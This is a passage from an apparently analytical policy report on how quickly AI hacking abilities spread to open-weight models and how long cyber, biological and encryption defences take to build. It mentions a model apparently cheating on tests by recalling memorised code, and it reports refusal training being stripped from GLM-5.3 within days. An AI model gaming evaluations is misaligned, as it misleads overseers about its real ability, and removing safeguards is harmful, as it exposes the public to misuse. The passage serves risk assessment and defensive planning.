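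Britain responded to Zero Energy in a more routine way. When AISI published the result, the NCSC advised organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, take offline any old systems they cannot monitor, and treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Both agencies had settled roles and acted without a new order or a disputed power. But Haigh admitted that none of the advice was new, so many organisations had presumably ignored it before, and the NCSC cannot make most of them follow it now.

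### Evidence that would settle the question

Published forecasts would show whether tests give dependable warning. Before each new generation of models, AISI could state which of its simulations it expects the models to complete, and by when. If the forecasts for 2027 were usually right to within a month or two, governments could use them to time their preparations. If AISI kept underestimating the models, planners would have to start on any defence that takes a long time to build without waiting for a test.

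Testers could also retest older models with newer tools. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy with better supporting software or a larger budget, the ability would have existed before anyone detected it, and the true warning time would be shorter than the published results suggest. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This will show whether the Astra models depended on the router error.

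To find out whether governments use warnings, investigators need four dates for each case: when a developer first saw the warning sign, when it told the authorities, when the authorities chose a response, and when that response was in place. For Astra, the public knows only that OpenAI's doubts arose by August and that it finished its safeguards by early September. In the Australian case, the months of the breach and the notification are known, but not when OpenAI discovered the breach, which would show whether to blame its monitoring or its reporting. A biological warning would be harder to improvise a response to than Mythos was, and an exercise could simulate one safely. Officials would receive a realistic test result without notice, and observers would record how long the officials took to find the right agency, confirm the result and order the first supplies.

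## How fast capabilities reach smaller groups

The diffusion lag (D in the timing rule) determines how long a government can control a capability by dealing with a few companies, and how long defenders have to prepare after it first appears. In June 2026, a single letter was enough to take Claude Mythos 5 out of use because only Anthropic held the weights. Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3 this way after Z.ai published its weights at the end of August.

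### Routes

Capabilities spread most slowly through cheaper training. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, smaller companies can eventually train a model that only the largest could once afford. Publishing the weights is much faster, because everyone with enough computing power gets the model on the same day, including people who could never have trained it. Theft gives the thief the model just as quickly, and everyone else gets it too if the thief publishes the weights.

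A company can also copy some of the abilities of a rival's model by asking it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation. It saves the company part of the cost of working out how to train such a model. The rival can ban accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it cannot sell access to its model without showing customers the answers.

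Once a model is available, lower running costs let smaller groups use it. A criminal gains little from published weights without the money to run them, so D may end for states and large gangs some time before it ends for a lone attacker.

These routes often work together. A well-funded company can train a model close to the frontier for less than the leader spent, perhaps with help from the leader's outputs, and then publish the weights. Individuals then have access to it years before they could have trained anything like it.

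### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models two effects of improvements in chips or training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance.

One analysis considers three groups: large investors who push the frontier forward, smaller companies with substantial budgets, and individuals or academics with little money. In this analysis, the large investors discover a new capability first. As costs fall, the smaller companies acquire it, and eventually so do the individuals and academics. But the large investors benefit from the same improvements, so by then they have better capabilities.

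Suppose that a model with a dangerous capability costs C to train today, that the cost falls by a factor of f each year, and that a group can spend B. The group has to wait

t = log(C/B) / log f years.

If the model costs $100 million and the cost falls tenfold a year, it costs $10 million after one year and $1 million after two. A person with $10,000 has to wait four years. The wait depends on f, the factor by which the cost falls each year, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table gives the wait for three budgets, starting from the same $100 million.

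| Yearly fall in cost | $10 million budget | $1 million budget | $10,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If a government needs two years to build a defence against a group with $1 million, it has plenty of time at the slowest rate but finishes almost a year late at the fastest.

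The cost of image recognition fell at a rate close to the slow end of the range. Pilz and colleagues cite figures that put the cost of training a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy at more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Two trends account for most of this fall. The computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months (2.5-fold a year), and the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year). Together they give about 3.6-fold a year.

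The waits in the table account only for better methods, and better chips would shorten them further. If chips keep improving at that rate, the slowest estimate rises from 3-fold to about 4.2-fold a year, and the group with $1 million waits 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: each group's spending stays constant, all groups learn of improvements at once, and nobody gets a model without training it. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending and kept some of their methods secret, which makes followers wait longer. But published weights let followers use a model without training it, which shortens the wait by far more than higher spending and secrecy lengthen it.

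The lags researchers measured in 2026 were mostly between four and seven months, much too short for a small group to have trained its own model. If costs fall between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, the formula implies that a developer matching the leader after five months through cheaper training alone needs between about a fifth and two-thirds of the leader's original budget, which only a large company has. D therefore depends less on what criminals can afford than on whether a rich developer close to the frontier decides to publish its model.

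The performance effect helps defenders somewhat, because the companies with the best models can use them to detect and stop attacks that use weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues describe several ways this advantage could fail. If extra ability stops making a practical difference beyond some level, followers catch up, and the leaders' only remaining advantage is that they can run more copies. Some attacks may also be inherently easier than defending against them. For example, a very good model for predicting the shapes of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one.

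### The falling price of use

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. A 13-fold yearly rate would have produced at most about a 47-fold fall in that time, so some abilities evidently get cheaper much faster than average.

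Lambert guessed that running a model the size of Mythos might cost $10,000 a day. If the price of hacking ability fell at Epoch AI's average rate, the same work would cost about $770 a day after one year and $60 after two. Nobody has shown that it does, but the cost barrier Lambert describes will probably not last long.

AISI found that open-weight models were already cheaper in July than closed models of similar ability, based on developers' advertised prices. A full-length run on AISI's 32-step company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far. On shorter tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

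### The lag before GLM-5.3

AISI measured the lag by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

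GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. Larger computing budgets and a fuller set of 96 tasks did not change which closed models they matched.

On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at keeping a long plan going.

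The lag was longer in 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September of that year were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not try to maximize their performance, so the true lags may be shorter.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, reached a similar figure by another method. It timed experts on hacking tasks and found the task length at which a model's success rate fell to 50 per cent. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten professionals, and that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could manage tasks about half as long.

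An attacker may be able to make up for an open model's lag behind closed models by spending more to run it. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to work with, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the recent pace of progress, a gain of that size takes about ten months. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, a patient user of last winter's open model could match the newest closed model running on a small budget. The low price of open models makes this more likely.

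### Kimi K3 and the 32-step network

AISI had warned that its July results did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The next leading open model, Kimi K3, did not repeat them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

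One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, but Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

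On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3, an open model, also finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. No model had done that before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than four months earlier.

The gap was wide when measured by average steps, but already closing when measured by first success on the same test. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, although someone in a real company might notice the first failed attempts.

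### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Axios reported GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later, and a two-week delay in publishing the weights brings the interval to 143 days, just under five months. The true D is a little longer because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. The interval applies only to the abilities in which GLM-5.3 actually matched Mythos Preview.

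Building working attacks seems to be one of them. The Chrome attacks came from ExploitBench, and the difference between GLM-5.3's 50 successes and Mythos Preview's 56 is small enough to be chance. In a test of Anthropic's own, the model must take complete control of a running program. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 did this in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, and that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos managed 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With 100 tasks, the difference between 4 and 6 per cent could also be chance.

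Open models thus went from no successes on this test to nearly the level of Mythos Preview in about two months, between one version of GLM and the next. A planner who had watched only earlier open models would have had little warning.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3, which in one session found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack from them within a day. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from public information about two known flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40.

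Refusal training did little to slow the spread. Kumari writes that several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. In Anthropic's modified version, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 per cent on one standard set of harmful requests and 2 per cent on another. The model's general scientific ability stayed much the same.

In an independent assessment published on 17 September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI based the four-month estimate on an index of four benchmarks, built with a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* gives three of GLM-5.3's scores: 40.4 per cent on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4 per cent on ExploitGym and 7.7 per cent on OSS-Fuzz.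 Some of the American models in the comparison were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was probably less far behind the models the public could use.

Epoch AI's index gives a longer lag than CAISI's four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The difference determines whether the abilities of Mythos Preview have spread, because it appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3. If the lag is six or seven months, GLM-5.3 only matches the best closed models of January or February, which were much weaker.

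The lag estimates may differ partly because they are measured from different baselines. CAISI's earlier charts use a trend line through the leading American models, and Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of its own trend. A model could be only four months behind such a line and still be far behind Mythos Preview. The choice of tasks also matters, because GLM-5.3 will do better on an index that gives more weight to building attacks.

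| Who measured | Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | released January–September 2025 | internal tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research | several | 291 tasks timed against experts | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | index of four benchmarks | about 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7 |

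Every 2026 estimate of the lag is well under a year, and for planning this agreement is more useful than the differences between the estimates. A defence that takes longer than seven months to put in place will come too late unless work starts before the capability appears. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest network. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a model of similar ability will be free to download between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of cases, and Kimi K3 shows that a leading open model can fail to match a jump in capability that another one matches a month later.

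### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was preparing to list its shares when it published its tests. In the same publication, it called on governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including successors to GLM-5.3.

This is a good reason to look for other evidence, and there is some for the capability results. CAISI's findings broadly match Anthropic's, and a company gains little in sales by announcing that a free model is nearly as good as the one it thought too dangerous to release. Z.ai has the opposite interest and also rated its model highly. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

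Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more suspicion than its capability scores, because Anthropic tested its own protections against techniques it had chosen. It also can't publish a test in which outsiders alter Claude's weights, because outsiders don't have them. AISI's experience with earlier open models still supports the comparison's basic conclusion.

### Where the gap is wider

The lag varies with the task, and is shortest for recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out. The security company AISLE took examples that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos and gave the relevant code to other models, some of them small and open. The Decoder reports that all eight models caught a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured. But AISLE had already located the relevant code, and finding it is much of the work in a program with millions of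 lines.

Open-weight models have more difficulty matching closed models on long attacks. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated operations based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap is too large to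 be explained by that alone.

The gap in ability can be this wide even though the lag is short, because closed models improved so quickly during 2026. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. That lag is a little longer than the other estimates. Both effects in the model of Pilz and colleagues are visible here, since anyone could download a model close to Mythos Preview on some tasks, but by then the leaders had Astra.

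Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill also comes from memory. Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare with, so these tests overstate the danger. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory, so the tests may overstate the danger for every model. It is unclear whether correcting for memory would widen or narrow the gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models.

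Semgrep, which sells security tools, found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool on a test of detecting one common kind of flaw. Its co-founder Drew Dennison nevertheless told SC Media that open models had not caught up with Mythos's most consequential abilities. He said this before GLM-5.3 appeared, and the new model's results on building attacks weaken his point.

### Skill, money and motive

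Having the model does not make someone a capable attacker. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that companies with early access got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. The testing company XBOW found that Mythos was not as good at confirming that an attack worked as it was at reading code, and that it sometimes overstated how serious a flaw was. A beginner might therefore spend weeks on false leads that an expert would quickly rule out.

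Attackers seem to need less skill than before. Anthropic's researchers spent less than an hour on their browser attack, but they were specialists who knew what to ask for and could recognise a good answer. A fairer test would give GLM-5.3 to people with no background in security and compare them with similar people who have only a search engine. Without that comparison, the 20 minutes and $20.40 are evidence of what the model saves an expert, but not of how much it would help an amateur.

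Running the full GLM-5.3 takes a great deal of computing power, as Tom's Hardware points out, but an attacker can rent that power by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser using $1,000 worth of computing, a sum that excludes casual attackers more than criminals. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already published repairs for the flaws but had not yet delivered them to users.

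Motive is the hardest part to measure. According to the blog post *GLM-5.3*, which relays Lambert's argument, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This suggests that few people both wanted to do great harm with it and knew how. But the evidence is weak, because no one keeps records of misuse for a model that runs on private machines, as a developer can for a closed model. An investigator who finds a break-in may never learn whether a model helped, or which one.

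These obstacles lengthen the time between a model's release and the harm people do with it, and D does not include that time. A government could count on a few extra weeks or months while criminals learn to use a new model. It would be unwise to count on more, because most of what people learn from using one open model applies to the next.

### Whether biology would follow the same course

Almost all the measured lags are for hacking, and AISI warns against using its figures to draw conclusions about other abilities. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter, and there are reasons to expect either.

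Training a model to hack is unusually easy because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked. A developer can run millions of attempts and reward the successes. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way in controlled environments. An experiment with a virus needs a laboratory, may take weeks and often fails for undocumented reasons. Developers behind the frontier may therefore take longer to match a frontier model's help with laboratory work than they took to match Mythos at hacking. Filtering dangerous material out of their training data would delay them further.

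The lag could also be close to zero, because specialised biological models need far less computing than general ones. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A university group could afford that. If a dangerous capability first appeared in such a model, it would start outside the frontier companies and their safeguards, with no period in which only a few large developers had it.

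General models offer some evidence on safeguards. In an assessment published on 17 July, NIST's CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with (NIST, 2026). GLM-5.2 therefore restricts access to the biological information it can provide less than those models do, but the result does not show how much of that information would help someone develop a weapon.

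AISI's method would work here too. Testers could give matched groups of novices either an older closed model or a newer open one, set them harmless versions of the relevant laboratory tasks, and measure how many months apart equally helpful models were released. They would have to repeat the comparison with specialised biological models, for which a frontier developer's release date may be the wrong starting point.

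## How long defences take to build

In 2026, hacking abilities took roughly four to seven months to reach models that anyone can download. The British government now fixes known weaknesses in its systems much faster than that, in about eight days. Replacing encryption standards takes far longer. The United States began replacing its standards in 2016 and expects to finish moving its own systems to the new ones in 2035.

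### What Project Glasswing gave defenders

Companies that repaired their own products could do a lot in the 143 days between the start of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

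Nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the 10,000 they have since repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that public counts leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own software. The public figures cover only open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searches this software itself and reports what it finds. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

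| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, some of which may be false alarms. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers, because the people who check and report flaws could not keep up.

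VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs. It also calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of repairs rose by 15. KIberblick attributes the difference to the counting method. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the total of 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and had a reason to write a sharp headline, but by either count, discovery was much faster than repair.

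Anthropic reported many of the flaws recently, so these figures do not give a typical repair time. In May the company said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. Maintainers had by then repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably left out the slow cases. Companies repaired their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

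### The strain on maintainers

A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw has to reproduce it, judge its severity, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet connections, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The article also reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

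Many reports also proved less important than the model had rated them. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Each rejected report still took hours of a volunteer's time.

More money can add repair capacity within months. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to set up a national clearinghouse for software flaws. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project called Lightwell. It repaired over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software between June and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Lightwell also adapts repairs to the old versions that banks and other customers still run. But the number repaired is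 small compared with the tens of thousands of suspected flaws still unchecked.

### Installing the repair

Many organisations are slow to install software patches. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from a US think tank, cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15 per cent installed patches at least monthly, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Almost half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about stopping their operations. Some of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue patches. Glasswing seems to have left out the main makers of industrial equipment, such as Siemens.

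Installing software fixes slowly is becoming more dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. An organisation that updates every quarter may be at greater risk just after a fix is released than it was before.

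Britain's central monitoring service helped cut the government's repair time from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine reported that officials also used frontier AI in separate internal events to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then repaired. A small water company has no such service and may have nobody to install a repair at short notice.

### When repairs cause outages

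In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities called for urgent updates. A series of outages followed in mid-November. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the work on PHP caused some limited outages and delays, but that most of the large failures had other explanations or no explanation.

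| Outage | Date in November | Explanation given | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11–12 | Defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | Yes, by the company |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | Old equipment; a contractor's router under suspicion | No |
| United Airlines | 16 | None | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Software bug affecting internal hardware | Yes, by the company |
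| Apple | 17 | Faulty internal update | Yes, by the company |
| Marriott | 17 | Unspecified "technical issue" | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | Maintenance, which an official linked to the PHP repairs | Partly |

KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* gives most of these dates. The suspicion about the router comes from Protos' *LIVE* (2026), and TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) confirms that several organisations had not identified a cause. The companies' explanations are reasonable evidence, though no outside investigator has confirmed them.

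Only the NSA outage has been officially linked to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after the PHP repairs. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft did not say what its summer fix was for, so its outage is weak evidence of hurried security work. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe that efforts to make systems safer had unintentionally caused the disruptions, but nobody has shown this for most of them.

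The NSA case is still a warning about very short repair times. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, which would mean giving up most of the time they normally have to test an update. They can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to undo the change. Both precautions need spare equipment and trained staff, which an organisation has to have before the urgent repair arrives.

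### Biological lead times

Leicht and Phillips-Robins give no durations for the slow biological defences they describe, but the response to COVID-19 provides some.

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, just under 11 months later. Giving half of the world's people a first dose took until about November 2021, some 22 months after the genome was published. The G7 countries have since backed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Meeting it would cut the time to a first vaccine by more than two-thirds, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health services would have to deliver them.

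A test may show that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it cannot show which pathogen an attacker would choose. Researchers can begin on the vaccine itself only when they know the pathogen, and they may not know it until after an attack. Before then, a government can build factories, pay for research on families of viruses and make arrangements for clinical trials.

Protective equipment does not have this problem, because a good respirator filters out many different pathogens. But emergency production was slow in the pandemic, even with manufacturers all over the world trying to raise output. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 9 April 2021, 435 days later, supplies had recovered enough for the US Food and Drug Administration to advise hospitals to stop disinfecting disposable respirators for reuse.

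Pathogen surveillance means looking for signs of a disease in places such as sewage, hospitals and airports. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national sewage monitoring system in September 2020 and published data from about 400 sites in February 2022, roughly 17 months later. The sites tested for a virus that scientists had already described, and an unknown pathogen is harder to find. As of October 2026, Britain's £100 million laboratory for detecting and tracking biological threats had only been promised funding, so most of the time needed to set it up is still ahead.

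Screening of DNA orders could be quicker to set up, because many large suppliers already do it voluntarily. A US framework published in April 2024 gave federally funded researchers about a year before they had to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, shortly after that year ended, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress was still asking Congress to make screening a legal duty. The lead time for this defence depends mostly on whether a government keeps to its decision.

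### Encryption: a plan begun long before the threat

Online banking, private messages and most websites depend on encryption methods called RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. These methods are secure because they rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but governments have had a clear warning for over 30 years.

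In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements for encryption methods that quantum computers could break. It chose the first designs in 2022 and published three finished standards in August 2024. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* notes that NIST will begin to phase out the old methods by 2030. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030, protect digital signatures by the end of 2031, and move their remaining systems by 2035. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports similar dates for Britain, with plans due by 2028, high-priority systems moved by 2031 and everything moved by 2035. If the US meets its 2035 deadline, its effort will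 have taken 19 years, including eight to produce the first finished standards.

An attacker can also copy encrypted data now and keep it until a quantum computer can read it. If data must stay secret for S years, the new encryption has to be in place S years before the threat arrives, so the timing rule becomes

L + S > W + D.

For example, a medical record encrypted the old way in 2034 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has a computer that can break that encryption before 2044. In a 2024 interview published by AIwire, NIST's representative mentioned estimates that such a machine was 10 to 15 years away. The agency wanted to solve the problem that far in advance to protect information for a long time.

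Parts of the move to post-quantum encryption have gone quickly because a few companies control the browsers and networks involved and can update them centrally. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025 more than half of the traffic that people sent through the company's network used the new encryption. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* gives 73 per cent for December 2026. Physical devices will take much longer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that the parts of a device that check its basic software may be impossible to update after purchase. A government that buys the wrong equipment this year may therefore have to replace it all.

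### What the lattice results changed

Two of the three new standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model. One of them gives a new quantum attack on lattices with the kind of structure these standards use. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.

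CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break either standard. Two numbers describe the lattices: n, the size of each structured component, and k, the number of components. For a fixed k, the time the attack needs grows roughly as

n^(c log n),

where c is a constant. This is far slower than exponential growth. Leaving out all the constants and counting in powers of two, a doubling of n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, while exponential growth would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Cryptographers had believed that security rose much faster with n than it does.

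But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k, and the attack's constant factors are enormous at that size. CIRG estimates that even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, compared with about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Older attacks would need fewer operations, but even they are far from feasible.

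The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards in practice. It advises organisations to continue the transition, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old encryption. It also recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations, designing systems so that owners can replace a method quickly, and standardising more kinds of design. Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. The third US standard, SLH-DSA, does not use lattices.

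On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. It will also reconsider how long the old methods can safely stay in use. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that a faster timetable will follow, but that NIST has given no new dates.

Other discoveries had made the old methods look less safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a 23 November paper in which researchers used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient. On 2 December, US agencies revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not identify the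 discoveries.

AI has therefore probably shortened the time left, and governments can respond by speeding up a programme that already has standards, deadlines and working products. If NIST had started only after this news and taken the same eight years, it would have published its first standards in late 2034.

### Comparing the lead time with the time available

The timing rule, L > W + D, gives different results for a power company and for a supply of respirators. In both cases, W is assumed to be zero and D is set to 143 days, the measured time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. Using that figure for biology is an assumption, since nobody has measured the lag there.

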